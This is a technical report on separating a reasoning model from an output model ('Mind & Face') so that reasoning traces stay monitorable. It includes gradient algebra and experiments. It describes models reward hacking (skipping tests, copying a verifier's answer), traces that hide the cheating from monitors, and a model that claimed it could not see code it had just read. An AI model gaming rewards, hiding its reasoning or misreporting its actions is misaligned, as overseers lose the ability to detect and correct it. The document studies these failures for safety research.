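# How separating a reasoning model from an output model can fail

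## What a separated reasoner and output model is

A separated reasoner and output model is an AI system design in which one language model, the reasoner, works through a request in writing, and a second, the output model, reads that reasoning and writes the answer the user sees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, proposed the design to keep the written reasoning informative for the people overseeing the system. Reasoning models ordinarily do both jobs with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training that makes such a model's answers look better may also make its reasoning look better, and a developer who checks the reasoning for misbehaviour may then find fewer signs of it even though it continues.

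### Reasoning traces and outcome reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. In the early 2020s researchers found that models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. Developers later trained models to write at length before they act or answer. OpenAI's o1 is an early example of these reasoning models. The text a model writes while working on a problem, before the answer, is its reasoning trace, or trace for short. Many papers use the term "chain of thought" instead.

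Developers train this ability largely by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is trained to repeat those that score well. In the simplest case the score is an outcome reward, which a program computes only from the final output or its effects. In each attempt, the model receives a problem and writes a trace, then an output, which may be an answer, a piece of code or a command to a computer. A scorer (an answer key, a set of software tests or another language model) gives the output a numerical score. An algorithm then changes the weights so that the tokens of a high-scoring attempt become more probable in similar situations and those of a low-scoring attempt less probable.

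The trace is part of the attempt too, so reasoning that tends to come before correct answers becomes more common, even though nobody has graded it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares traces to activations, the internal numbers a network computes between input and output, because training shapes both only through what they contribute to a well-rewarded answer. A trace can therefore contain things that the reward discourages in outputs, such as an intention to cheat. By contrast, a trace that an ordinary chatbot writes on request is part of its output, so training has pushed it to look helpful and harmless.

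The outcome reward often has two parts. A task reward measures whether the model solved the problem. An output penalty marks down unwanted content in the output, whether that is a forbidden word or anything a judging model objects to. The total is a plain sum:

training reward = task reward + output penalty

where the penalty is zero or negative. Most of the trouble with traces in what follows comes from the penalty.

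### Why developers want traces they can monitor

A monitor is a person or a model that reads traces to detect misbehaviour, and monitorability is how well a monitor can detect or predict misbehaviour from the trace. In this context, the misbehaviour researchers have studied most is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward while defeating the purpose of the task. For example, a coding model that has to make a program pass its tests can disable the tests instead of repairing the program.

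OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) shows how traces can help a monitor catch misbehavior. The researchers were training a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini on coding tasks. They gave it a partly written code repository and told it to make all the tests pass. They used GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, as the monitor, with a simple prompt. In one attempt, the model planned in its trace to define a test hook that always skips, then added that hook to the repository. Other traces contained the words "Let's hack". The monitor caught far more of the hacks when it saw traces along with actions than when it saw actions alone. OpenAI expects the gap to widen as the work grows more complex, since a reviewer would struggle to find one planted bug in 10,000 lines of new code.

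Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace reveals so much, the first stronger than the second. The first is that on hard tasks the model has to write its reasoning down. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading systems, information flows from earlier layers of the network to later ones, and it can return to the earlier layers only through the tokens the model has already written. A long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. The second reason is that on easier tasks the model tends to reason in writing even though it doesn't need to. A monitor that depends on this tendency will still catch things, but changes in training can remove the tendency.

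According to a comment in the discussion thread *o1 is a bad idea*, traces that reflect a model's actual reasoning let developers notice when their other methods have failed to give it the goals they intended, and then try again. Monitoring does not itself make the system better behaved. Korbak and colleagues mention that developers have also used traces to find broken evaluations, and cases where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently because of it.

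### What happened when OpenAI trained against a monitor

If a monitor can spot cheating in a trace, the obvious next step is to use it in training. OpenAI tried this in the same coding environments by lowering the model's reward whenever the trace set off the monitor.

The penalised model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than a baseline model without the penalty, but it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one trace, the penalised model considered how a counter in the program should behave and where a fix belonged. Its patch then replaced the test's check with a line that does nothing. This is usually called obfuscation, which means that the model keeps misbehaving but the monitor can no longer see it in the trace.

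OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor in these training runs could read only the trace, so a patch that any reviewer would have found suspicious went through unseen. The finding is also limited to one developer and one family of coding tasks. OpenAI still recommended that developers put no strong optimisation pressure directly on the traces of their most advanced models. It urged extreme caution even with light pressure, which seemed to help in the experiments, because developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. In practice, this advice leaves developers to grade outputs and actions.

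The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, took up the advice in its *Issue Brief* (2026), recommending that developers, all else equal, not train traces to "look nice". It allowed for exceptions because future research might show that direct supervision of reasoning is worth the loss of monitorability. The advice has proved hard to follow. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes, for at least the second time. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders also had access to traces in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Separating the reasoner from the output model doesn't prevent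 this kind of mistake, because a grader that receives the reasoner's trace still grades it, whichever model writes the answer.

Training seems to matter more here than a model's ability to hide its reasoning when it learns of a monitor. OpenAI measured how well reasoning models can control their own traces and found that current models struggle to do so, even when told in the prompt that a monitor is reading. Larger models have more control over their traces, but longer reasoning and further training after the initial stage both reduce it.

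Even if a developer follows this advice and grades only outputs, the trace can still change. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that rewarding good-looking outputs could affect the trace too, because much the same weights produce both. Researchers call a change in the trace caused by rewarding only the output "feedback spillover". They distinguish parametric spillover, which occurs through the shared weights, from conditional spillover, which occurs because the output depends on the trace, so training reinforces traces that lead to approved outputs. Kokotajlo's proposal addresses the shared weights.

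### The two-model design

Kokotajlo called his proposal "Shoggoth + Face". A shoggoth is a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and people in the field already used it as a joking image for the strange thing behind a chatbot's friendly manner. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, from July 2025, credits him with the idea but calls the reasoner the "mind" and the output model the "face". The follow-up by Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, uses the name "Mind & Face" and notes that Kokotajlo finds it clearer than the original.

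When the system is in use, a request passes through it in four steps:

1. The user's prompt goes to the mind.
2. The mind writes a trace, at whatever length the problem needs, and usually reaches a conclusion in it. The developer's monitor can read this text.
3. The mind stops, and the system hands the prompt and the trace to the face.
4. The face writes the output, and the user sees only that.

If a task takes several turns, such as work in a computer terminal, the system adds the result of each command to the text so far, and the reasoning model runs again.

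The two models can start out identical. In the research note's experiments, the researchers started both from the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and then trained them in tandem. The design requires two sets of weights that training can change independently. In a single model, an update that makes the output more presentable changes the same weights that produce the trace. After the split, an update for the trace's or the output's tokens changes only the model that produced them.

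The output penalty can still affect the mind's training, depending on how the developer assigns the reward. In the plain version of Mind & Face, both models train on the sum of the task reward and the output penalty, which the scorer computes from the face's output. The mind's score therefore falls when the face writes something objectionable. A developer can instead train the mind on the task reward only and the face on the full sum. Drori and colleagues call this reward targeting and treat it as a second measure that can be used with or without the split. The table shows which reward applies to which text.

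| Training set-up | What trains the trace | What trains the output |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Task reward and output penalty | Task reward and output penalty, in the same weights |
| Mind & Face, plain | Task reward and output penalty | Task reward and output penalty, in separate weights |
| Mind & Face with reward targeting | Task reward only | Task reward and output penalty, in separate weights |

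Kokotajlo has described how a commercial system might use this design. The mind would be the company's flagship model, and the face would be a separate model that turns the mind's trace and conclusion into the kind of answer human raters score highly. For a long time he thought companies would be put off by the expense.

The split is one of several techniques meant to keep reasoning traces accurate. A commenter in the *o1 is a bad idea* thread lists it next to the paraphraser, a model that rewords the trace to remove meanings hidden in particular phrasings. The commenter ranks models that use such techniques as safer than models trained to reason at length without them, and ranks both as safer than systems that reason in internal numbers instead of text. The commenter predicts the reverse order for capability and expects companies to move towards the less readable systems.

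### Three arrangements that look alike

Several kinds of system look the same to the user, who sees a pause, perhaps some text about the reasoning, and then an answer. Only one of them separates the reasoning model from the output model in the sense used here.

The simplest version is a single model with a hidden reasoning trace. OpenAI described o1 this way and argued that a hidden chain of thought gives developers an opportunity to monitor the model, provided they don't train policy compliance or user preferences onto it. Hiding the trace limits who can read it, but the same model writes both the trace and the answer, so a penalty on the answer still changes the weights that produce the trace.

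Other systems add a summarizer, a model that condenses the trace for users but doesn't write the answer. OpenAI suggested something similar alongside its March 2025 advice, because unrestricted traces may break the developer's own content rules. A separate summarizer or sanitizer could give users an acceptable version and leave the original unchanged. A summarizer also addresses a concern that Korbak and colleagues raise, that showing traces to the public could push developers to supervise them directly so that they look safe. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure for much the same reason. But the reasoning model still produces the answer, so training on the answer still affects that model.

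In the full split, the second model writes the answer itself. This split can be combined with a summarizer. Kokotajlo has suggested a three-model version in which the mind reasons, the face answers, and a summarizer gives users an accurate account of the trace with dangerous or private details removed. A company that runs a summarizer has some of the components for a split, but not the benefit the split is meant to provide, because its reasoning model still learns from every reward on the answer.

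### The leaked-answer example

This report uses one example throughout. A model receives a question along with a remark that gives the answer away, such as "My professor told me the correct answer is B". The model uses the remark and answers B. Training rewards the correct answer but reduces the reward if the output mentions the remark.

Drori and colleagues built an experiment of this kind, using a language model to judge whether a text mentions the hint. They chose the correct answer at random, so reasoning about the question couldn't help a model find it. A model that keeps answering correctly must therefore be using the hint, and if its trace doesn't mention the hint, the trace omits what produced the answer.

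With a single model, the penalty trains the weights against mentioning the professor, and nothing limits that effect to the output. The split is meant to limit it. The mind writes that the professor's remark gives B as the answer and that it will go with B. The monitor reads this and flags it. The face is trained to leave the professor out, so it answers B, perhaps with a line of explanation. The user learns no more about the leak than with a single model, and may be misled about where the answer came from. Only the developer benefits, because they still have a record of what happened.

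The promise can fail in four ways. Reward may still shape the mind's reasoning, because a trace that never mentions the professor makes it easier for the face to write an output that escapes the penalty. The mind may use the leak without recording it, since it can copy a letter from the prompt without writing out any reasoning. The face may misreport the mind's reasoning, for instance by telling the user that B follows from a careful analysis that the trace does not contain. Once only the face has to be presentable, the trace, which users cannot see, may collect objectionable content, from contempt for the user to plans for worse cheating.

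## How output reward still reaches the reasoner

When a scorer grades only the output, reinforcement learning still changes how likely the model is to write the trace that came before it. This happens whether one set of weights generates both texts or separate sets generate them. A few lines of algebra show why, and show which part of the effect Kokotajlo's split removes and which part it leaves. The algebra explains the mechanism, but experiments are needed to measure how large the effect is in a real model.

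### One model writes both texts

Let x be the prompt, z the trace and y the output. The reward R depends only on the prompt and the output, and is again the sum of the task reward, T, and the output penalty, P:

R(x, y) = T(x, y) + P(x, y)

Given a prompt x, a model with weights θ writes a trace z with probability p(z | x; θ) and then an output y with probability p(y | x, z; θ). The vertical bar means "given", so the output's probability depends on both the prompt and the trace. Training aims to raise E[R], the average reward over many attempts. To do this, the algorithm needs the gradient, ∇θ E[R], which lists how fast the average reward changes with each weight. Moving the weights a small step along the gradient raises the average reward.

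A computer can't find this gradient by differentiating the reward itself, because the scorer may return only 1 or 0 and the output consists of separate words. The weights affect the average reward only by making some attempts more common and others rarer. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the standard solution, which is also known as REINFORCE. The rate of change of a probability equals the probability times the rate of change of its logarithm, and therefore

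∇θ E[R] = E[ R × ∇θ log p(z, y | x; θ) ]

Each sampled attempt therefore moves the weights in the direction that makes it more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward.

The probability of a whole attempt is the probability of the trace times the probability of the output given the trace. A logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the direction has two parts. Let g_trace be ∇θ log p(z | x; θ), the direction that makes the sampled trace more probable. Let g_output be ∇θ log p(y | x, z; θ), the direction that makes the sampled output more probable after that trace. Then

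∇θ E[R] = E[ (T + P) × (g_trace + g_output) ]

Multiplying out the brackets gives four products, and the penalty appears in two of them.

The product P × g_trace is conditional spillover. It makes a trace less likely if a penalised output followed it, even though the scorer never read the trace.

The product P × g_output applies to the output's tokens, but it changes θ, which also determines the trace. This effect is called parametric spillover. A step of size η along P × g_output changes the trace's log-probability by about η × P × (g_trace · g_output), where the dot is the inner product, which measures how much two directions overlap. The overlap should be large in a model that treats its trace and answer as similar kinds of text, as a small model may well do, and smaller in one that distinguishes them sharply.

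The two names refer to different causes with the same visible result, so a developer who sees a single model's traces become less frank can't tell from the traces which cause is responsible.

Ordinary training code contains both products. Yan and Hewitt (2026) use a typical version in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. For each prompt, their algorithm samples eight attempts, scores each one from the prompt and the output, and subtracts the group's average score. The resulting advantage multiplies the gradient of every token in the attempt, including those in the trace.

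According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), it is unclear whether such indirect pressure could produce encoded reasoning, in which the trace carries information in a form that people can't read. We can't tell from the algebra either, because training favours traces that lead to a lower penalty, and leaving something out, rewording it and encoding it could all lower the penalty.

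### Two models with separate weights

In Mind & Face the reasoner has its own weights, φ, and the output model has weights ψ. The average reward depends on both, and each model gets its own gradient:

reasoner: ∇φ E[R] = E[ (T + P) × ∇φ log p(z | x; φ) ]

output model: ∇ψ E[R] = E[ (T + P) × ∇ψ log p(y | x, z; ψ) ]

The penalty on the output's tokens now changes only ψ, and the probability of the trace doesn't depend on ψ. The two directions share no weights, so their overlap is exactly zero and parametric spillover is gone. Conditional spillover remains after the split because P still appears in the reasoner's update.

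To see what the surviving term does, hold the trace fixed and average over the outputs that might follow it. Let P̄(x, z) be the average penalty that the output model incurs after trace z. The penalty's contribution to the reasoner's update is then

E[ P̄(x, z) × ∇φ log p(z | x; φ) ]

A developer would get the same average update by grading every trace directly with the score P̄. The output model and the scorer together therefore act as a grader of traces, even in a company that follows OpenAI's advice and never shows a trace to a grader. They grade a trace by its effect on the output, so a frank trace gets the same score as a guarded one if the output model would write the same answer after either.

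Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that spillover from output reward has damaged the monitorability of OpenAI's models more than accidentally showing traces to graders in a small share of training has. This judgement is about single models, which have both kinds of spillover.

Conditional spillover is an instance of a general rule that Schulman and colleagues prove for any system with random steps. The gradient for each random step contains the gradient of its log-probability times the sum of all the costs that the step influences. The trace influences the output and the output incurs the penalty, so the penalty belongs in the trace's update. Computing this term requires a sampled value of the cost, but not the internal workings or probabilities of whatever lies between the trace and the cost. A developer could therefore replace the output model with another company's model, or with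 a human writer, and the reasoner would still learn from the penalty. In a task with several turns, an early trace can also influence later outputs, and its update then includes their penalties too.

### The leaked answer in numbers

In the example of the professor's remark, suppose the reasoner writes an open trace, which mentions the leaked answer, half the time and a silent trace, which doesn't, the other half. The output model mentions the leak with probability 0.8 after an open trace and 0.2 after a silent one. The system always uses the leak and answers B, which earns a reward of 1, and mentioning the leak in the output reduces the reward by 1. All these numbers are illustrative.

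The expected reward is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 after an open trace and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 after a silent one. The reasoner's tendency to be open depends on a logit, a number that the model converts into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, and higher logits correspond to higher probabilities. For a probability q, the rate of change with respect to the logit is q × (1 − q), here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gradient on the logit for openness is therefore

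0.25 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.15

The negative sign means that training makes open traces rarer, although nobody graded the trace.

Listing the four kinds of attempt gives the same figure. The fourth column is the rate at which the trace's log-probability rises with the logit for openness. This rate is the one-weight version of ∇φ log p(z | x; φ).

| Attempt | Probability | Reward | Direction for openness | Contribution |
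|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open trace, output mentions the leak | 0.4 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Open trace, output leaves it out | 0.1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Silent trace, output mentions the leak | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Silent trace, output leaves it out | 0.4 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.20 |

The contributions add up to −0.15. Training reinforces the open traces that earn the full reward, but silent traces earn it four times as often, so training favors them overall.

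If the output model stayed fixed and the algorithm used a step size of 1, about 22 average updates would reduce the share of open traces from a half to a tenth. The system would still use the professor's answer as often as before, but the monitor would find a record of it in one attempt out of ten.

### When the pressure disappears

Let a be the probability that the output model mentions the leak after an open trace, b the probability after a silent one, and C the cost of a mention. With q as the share of open traces, and with the task reward the same after either trace,

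gradient on the logit for openness = −C × q × (1 − q) × (a − b)

If a equals b, meaning the output model mentions the leak equally often after either trace, the gradient is zero. This is true however large the penalty is, and even if the output model mentions the leak every time. Schulman and colleagues give the general reason in their explanation of baselines. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, and a penalty that is the same on average after every trace acts on the reasoner as such a constant.

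The order of training therefore matters. If both models start from the same weights and train together, the output model has not yet learned to leave the leak out, so a and b may be far apart and most of the early training pressure falls on the reasoner. A developer can avoid this by freezing the reasoner's weights, training the output model until it mentions the leak equally rarely after both kinds of trace, and then resuming the reasoner's training.

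The output model will rarely behave exactly the same after open and silent traces. Suppose it reaches 0.05 after open traces and 0.02 after silent ones. With openness at one half, the gradient is −0.0075, a twentieth of the original. This is a large improvement, but a long training run can make up for a weak signal. For accidental trace grading, Redwood Research estimates that the effect of weak pressure grows in proportion to its strength times the number of attempts, at least under plain policy gradients with small steps, and knows of no strong evidence against this. If the same holds here, twenty times as many attempts would move the traces about as far as before. Some algorithms also divide each group's scores by their spread, which enlarges the penalty when every attempt in a group solves the task, because the penalty is then the only thing that varies.

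How often the output model slips also has to stay independent of how open the trace is when the traces are unlike those it was trained on. As the reasoner trains, it works on new problems and writes new kinds of trace. If the output model slips more often after the open ones, the gap between a and b returns. Continuing to train the output model should help, provided its training includes enough open traces.

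Freezing the reasoner permanently is safer. A developer could train the reasoner on task reward alone, then freeze it and apply the penalty only when training the output model. The penalty then can't change the reasoner's weights, but the reasoner also learns nothing from the later stage, even from tasks where the developer cares about both the reasoning and how the answer is presented.

The gradient can also change sign. An open trace might end with a reminder to leave the professor out of the answer, and the output model might follow it. If the probability of a mention after such a trace were 0.1, the expected reward would be 0.9, compared with 0.8 for a silent trace, and the gradient would be 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.8) = +0.025. The penalty would then train the reasoner to plan the concealment explicitly in its trace, where a monitor could read it. At the start of training, it seems more likely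 that an open trace would make a mention more probable, because language models tend to repeat what is already in their context.

### Reward targeting

Reward targeting deletes the term responsible for conditional spillover. The output model still trains on the full reward, and the reasoner's update becomes

E[ T × ∇φ log p(z | x; φ) ]

In the example, the system gets the task reward of 1 after either kind of trace, so the gradient on the logit for openness is 0.25 × (1 − 1) = 0.

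Targeting the penalty doesn't replace splitting the model, because in a single model the penalty on the output's tokens still changes the shared weights. Suppose one shared weight raises the logit for openness in the trace and the logit for a mention in the output by equal amounts. The mention probability changes with its logit at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, whether that probability is 0.8 or 0.2, so the penalty on the output's tokens contributes −0.16 to the gradient on that weight. When the developer splits the model, each half gets its own copy of the weight. The table gives the gradient on the copy that controls openness.

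| Set-up | Through the trace's tokens | Through the output's tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.31 |
| One model with reward targeting | 0 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Mind & Face, plain | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Mind & Face with reward targeting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two contributions are nearly equal only because of the numbers chosen, and real models share many weights to differing degrees. Which contributions are zero doesn't depend on the numbers, except that the trace's contribution under targeting is zero only because both kinds of trace solve the task equally often.

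Targeting has a drawback that follows from the same algebra. Under the full reward, the reasoner learns to write traces that help the output model avoid the penalty. Targeting removes that incentive, so the output model must learn to read a trace saying that the professor gave the answer, and then answer B without mentioning the professor. In one task that Drori and colleagues tried, the split and targeting together earned almost no reward.

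### Where reward targeting runs out

Targeting requires a task reward that the developer can compute separately from the penalty. This is easy for a mathematics problem with an answer key or a program with tests, but much of a chatbot's training has no separate task reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its single score becomes the reward. That score mixes correctness with tone, tact and whatever else the raters noticed.

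In the example, a correct answer that mentions the leak scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer that doesn't mention it. A developer who sees only the total can't tell which reward the reasoner should receive.

One response is to withhold the preference score from the reasoner and train it only on tasks with a separate check. This fits Kokotajlo's idea of an output model that specialises in pleasing raters, but the reasoner then gets no training on questions where human preference is the only available measure of a good answer, such as how to advise someone in a dispute. Another response is to ask raters, or a judging model, to score correctness and presentation separately. This works only as well as they can keep presentation from affecting the correctness score. Suppose a judge dislikes hearing about the professor and marks correctness down slightly, so that the "task" score averages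 0.9 after open traces and 1 after silent ones. The gradient on openness is then −0.025, so the task score brings back part of the penalty that the split was meant to remove.

A task score that excludes the penalty can still pass it on indirectly, because the score depends on what the output model writes, and the penalty has trained the output model. Suppose that, after an open trace, the output model finds it hard to answer B without revealing the professor, so it learns to give another answer 30% of the time. After a silent trace it always answers B. Open traces now earn an average task reward of 0.7 and silent ones earn 1, so the gradient on openness is 0.25 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.075, half the pressure in the plain split. The reasoner's update contains no penalty term, but it still favors silent traces because this output model scores higher after them. A developer could check for this by comparing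 task scores after open and silent traces during training.

The task reward also acts on the trace directly, by design. This helps a monitor when a problem is hard enough that the model must write out its steps. It doesn't help in the leaked-answer example, because answering B earns the full task reward whatever the trace records, and nothing in the targeted update favours an honest record over no record. A faulty task reward can do harm even without an output penalty. Yan and Hewitt trained models on such rewards, and their monitors missed most of the resulting reward hacking.

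## Experiments that trained the two models separately

The algebra shows which training pressures reach the reasoner. Their strength depends on the model, the task and, above all, how quickly the output model learns to leave out the unwanted content. Two studies have measured the strength of these pressures by training the reasoner (the "mind") and the output model (the "face") as separate models. One small team at MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, ran both studies under the supervision of Alex Turner and Alex Cloud. Both used small open-weight Qwen models on tasks that the team built or altered for the experiments.

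### The first runs, in July 2025

In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, Marks, Drori and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on text puzzles that a program can grade. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. They penalized the output in one of two ways. The word penalty subtracted min(a × n, b) from the score of an output that used a chosen word n times, where a is the penalty for each use and b is the maximum penalty. For the judge penalty, another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the output against a rubric.

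In the simpler puzzle, which involves no misbehaviour, the model reads descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and learns which ones set off a detector. It then works out whether a new object would set it off and briefly explains its answer. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in this output. In single-model runs, the word also became rarer in the traces, and it disappeared from them completely in one run that the researchers call cherry-picked. With a separate mind and face, the word sometimes remained in the traces, but the runs varied a great deal. Marks and colleagues count this as some positive evidence for the split, which seems about right.

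The model can pass the second puzzle only by cheating. It sees a grid of ones and zeros, has to find the size of the largest connected block of ones, and submits its answer by running a checking program in a terminal. The researchers added a random nonzero number to the stored answer, so the correct count is always rejected. To pass, the model has to open the checking program and copy the value of the variable GROUND_TRUTH, or rewrite the program to accept any answer.

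When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in outputs, single models almost stopped writing it in their traces and passed as often as before. Separating the reasoning model from the output model raised the phrase's frequency above that of the penalised single models in 5 of 10 runs and made no visible difference in the other five. Because the single models' frequency was already close to zero, five higher runs are stronger evidence of an effect than an even split would usually be.

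Tomek Korbak, the lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, pointed out in a comment that training can satisfy a word penalty through a shortcut. The last layer of a language model has a set of weights for each token, and lowering the weights for one word makes it rarer in everything the model writes. He suggested giving the trace and the output separate vocabularies, which would prevent the shortcut within a single model. The split also prevents it, because the mind has its own last layer. If the shortcut explained the whole effect, the split should have worked in nearly every run. Marks and colleagues take its partial success as some evidence of conditional spillover, which separate weights don't prevent.

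The word counts also overstate how much evidence of cheating the traces lost. Models trained under the word penalty typically replaced "ground truth" with "answer", and in one trace the model still wrote that the verifier expected the answer 22. A person reading that sentence would suspect cheating at once, but a keyword search would miss it.

### The judge penalty and the longer run

The judge penalty is closer to a real content rule. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, saw only the model's short explanation of why it was running a command, not the command itself or the trace, and graded whether the model was talking about reading the checking program. As training went on, the model mentioned reading the program less in both its outputs and its traces. In an early trace, it wrote that the program gave 7 as the correct answer. In later traces, it went back to the grid and tried the puzzle again without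 mentioning the program. In most attempts, the penalised model read the file and claimed in the same turn's output that it couldn't see the code. Unpenalised models made no such claims.

The pass rate was 93.8% without the penalty and 82.6% with it. An honest count always fails, so these are also roughly the rates of cheating. The penalty reduced cheating a little, but it reduced mentions of cheating much more.

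Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in a comment on the research note that this was very alarming. The judge's average penalty, when the researchers computed it on traces, had fallen from about 0.32 to about 0.13, while the pass rate fell by 11 points. This could mean that rewards which encourage hiding reduce performance too much to be attractive, or that the penalty had partly worked. Luke Marks replied with a longer run. The published runs lasted 10,000 episodes (attempts at the task). After 40,000 episodes, the average penalty computed on traces was 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, above the average of the shorter runs. More training may therefore have restored some of the cheating while removing more of the evidence. But this was a single run, and Marks was reluctant to infer much from it about competitiveness.

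The rubric is another reason for caution, because it reserved the cheating grade for cases where there was no doubt that the model was reading the program and "doing no legitimate reasoning". A model that admitted to reading the file but also counted the grid could avoid that grade, so some of the drop from 0.32 may reflect extra counting, although the sample traces also show real omissions. One reader spent two hours checking the judge's code and found no errors in the parts they reached.

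Shah also objected that the cheat takes little or no reasoning, that there was only one task, that the researchers designed the reward to produce hiding, and that cheating was the only way to score. Marks agreed with these caveats. Shah asked how hard the team had searched for the effect, because an effect that took a lot of searching would be good news for monitoring. Marks said it took very little searching. The two penalised words were the first the team tried, and the team needed only a few versions of the judge's prompt before the output penalty behaved reasonably.

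These exchanges mostly concern spillover in single models. The note covers the remedy in less detail and reports two-model results only for the word penalties. The team also ran the split with the judge, which took 30% longer, but the note doesn't report those results.

### Five ways of training

Drori and colleagues posted their follow-up in November 2025 and later revised it for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained models on three tasks and compared five set-ups on each: task reward alone, the full reward in one model, the full reward in one model with reward targeting, the plain split, and the split with targeting. Each result is an average over ten runs.

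The experiments measure monitorability by a detection rate, which is how often the check that produces the output penalty, either a word search or a judge, finds its target when it is also run on the trace. The detection rate is not used in training. A high training reward with a low detection rate indicates spillover. The values in the table are approximate readings from the published charts.

| Task and penalty | One model with the penalty | Split with reward targeting |
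|---|---|---|
| Terminal, word penalty | Reward 1.0, detection 0 | Reward 1.0, detection 0.85 |
| Terminal, judge penalty | Reward 0.45, detection 0.06 | Reward 0.53, detection 0.21 |
| Polynomials, text match | High reward, detection near 0 | Reward 1.0, detection 0.26 |
| Questions with hints, judge penalty | High reward, low detection | Reward near 0, detection about as high as without a penalty |

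The terminal task resembles the one from July but uses the larger Qwen3-8B. The model is given a reasoning puzzle and submits its answer to a Python script. The researchers randomised the accepted answer, so the model can pass reliably only by reading it from the script. One version of the task penalises the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script. The other uses a judge to penalise mentions of reading the script's code.

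With the word penalty, a single model nearly always submitted the right answer and almost never wrote "verifier" in its trace. The mitigations raised the detection rate, and the split with targeting raised it most, to about 0.85, without lowering reward. This is the best reported result for the design, but it has the same weakness as the July word counts, because a model can describe the cheating in its trace without writing "verifier".

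In the judge version, the monitor flagged only about 17% of traces even with no penalty, although the model nearly always took its answer from the script. The penalty cut this to 6%, and the split with targeting raised it to 21%. Drori and colleagues say that the combination entirely mitigates spillover, which is true relative to their unpenalised runs. But a developer who relied on this monitor would still miss about four cases in five, because separating the models can undo the penalty's effect on the trace but can't make the model record what it was already leaving out without a penalty.

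The training reward in this version was only about 0.53, although that was the highest of the set-ups compared. If the answers were nearly always correct, the penalty was presumably reducing the reward by almost half a point on average, and the face was still mentioning the script in many outputs.

### What the polynomial task shows

In the polynomial task, Qwen-14B receives a polynomial of degree 4 to 8 and has to factor its derivative. The penalty applies when the output contains the expanded derivative, which a model can avoid writing by using the product rule. For example, the derivative of (x − 1)²(x + 2)² is 4x³ + 6x² − 6x − 4 when expanded, but the product rule gives the factored form 2(x − 1)(x + 2)(2x + 1) directly. The prompt included worked examples of this method, but the model didn't use it before training.

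When only outputs were penalised, the expanded derivative disappeared from the single model's traces. With the split and targeting, it reappeared in about 26% of traces, which Drori and colleagues describe as most of its original presence, and the training reward was the same. The split without targeting restored it much less, and one commenter read the chart as showing a very slight improvement over the penalised single model.

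The same commenter had a more basic objection, which was that the penalised behaviour in the polynomial task is writing out the expanded derivative. If the trace doesn't contain the expansion, the behaviour didn't occur there, so the monitor hasn't missed anything. In the hint task, by contrast, a model can use the hint without mentioning it in its trace.

The researchers accepted this and now present the task as a case where training against an output monitor caused a big change in the kind of reasoning in the trace. They say explicitly that it is not an example of obfuscation, and they regret that the word "obfuscated" in the paper's title makes this confusion more likely. Because the task reward trains the model to factor, they find it weird to call the change obfuscation by treating factoring itself as the bad behaviour.

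Given this concession, one of the three tasks no longer counts as evidence about hidden misbehaviour. It still shows that a penalty on the output can change how a model approaches a problem, even in a trace that nobody grades. A developer might accept a switch to the product rule but object to a switch to a method that was harder to check.

### The hint task, where the reward collapsed

The leaked-answer example comes from the remaining task, which the researchers ran on Qwen3-4B. A penalised single model mentioned the hint much less often in its trace but still took its answer from the hint.

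Every mitigation helped the monitor here but lowered the training reward. The split alone and targeting alone each kept more of the mentions in the trace than the unprotected run did, and each lost some reward. Combining them, which had worked best in the terminal task, kept the detection rate close to that of the runs without a penalty, but the training reward fell almost to zero. A developer would not ship a system that earned so little reward, however informative its traces were.

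A total reward near zero doesn't show which part failed, because it combines a reward for answering correctly with a penalty for mentioning the professor. If the two are equal in size, the system could be answering correctly and mentioning the professor every time, answering wrongly and never mentioning the professor, or doing some mixture of the two. On questions with four options, a face that guessed at random and never mentioned the professor would average about 0.25. A total near zero therefore suggests that the face often mentioned the professor or failed to give a usable answer.

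Drori and colleagues don't explain the collapse in their summary, so this explanation is conjecture. The most likely cause seems to be that the output model reads about the professor in the prompt and again in an open trace, which makes it more likely to mention the professor. A penalised single model avoids this by dropping the hint from its trace, which makes a clean output easier to produce. Leaving the hint out defeats the monitor, and may also be part of how the single model earns its reward. Targeting and separation each remove some of the pressure to leave it out, which would explain why each alone lost some reward and both together lost nearly all of it.

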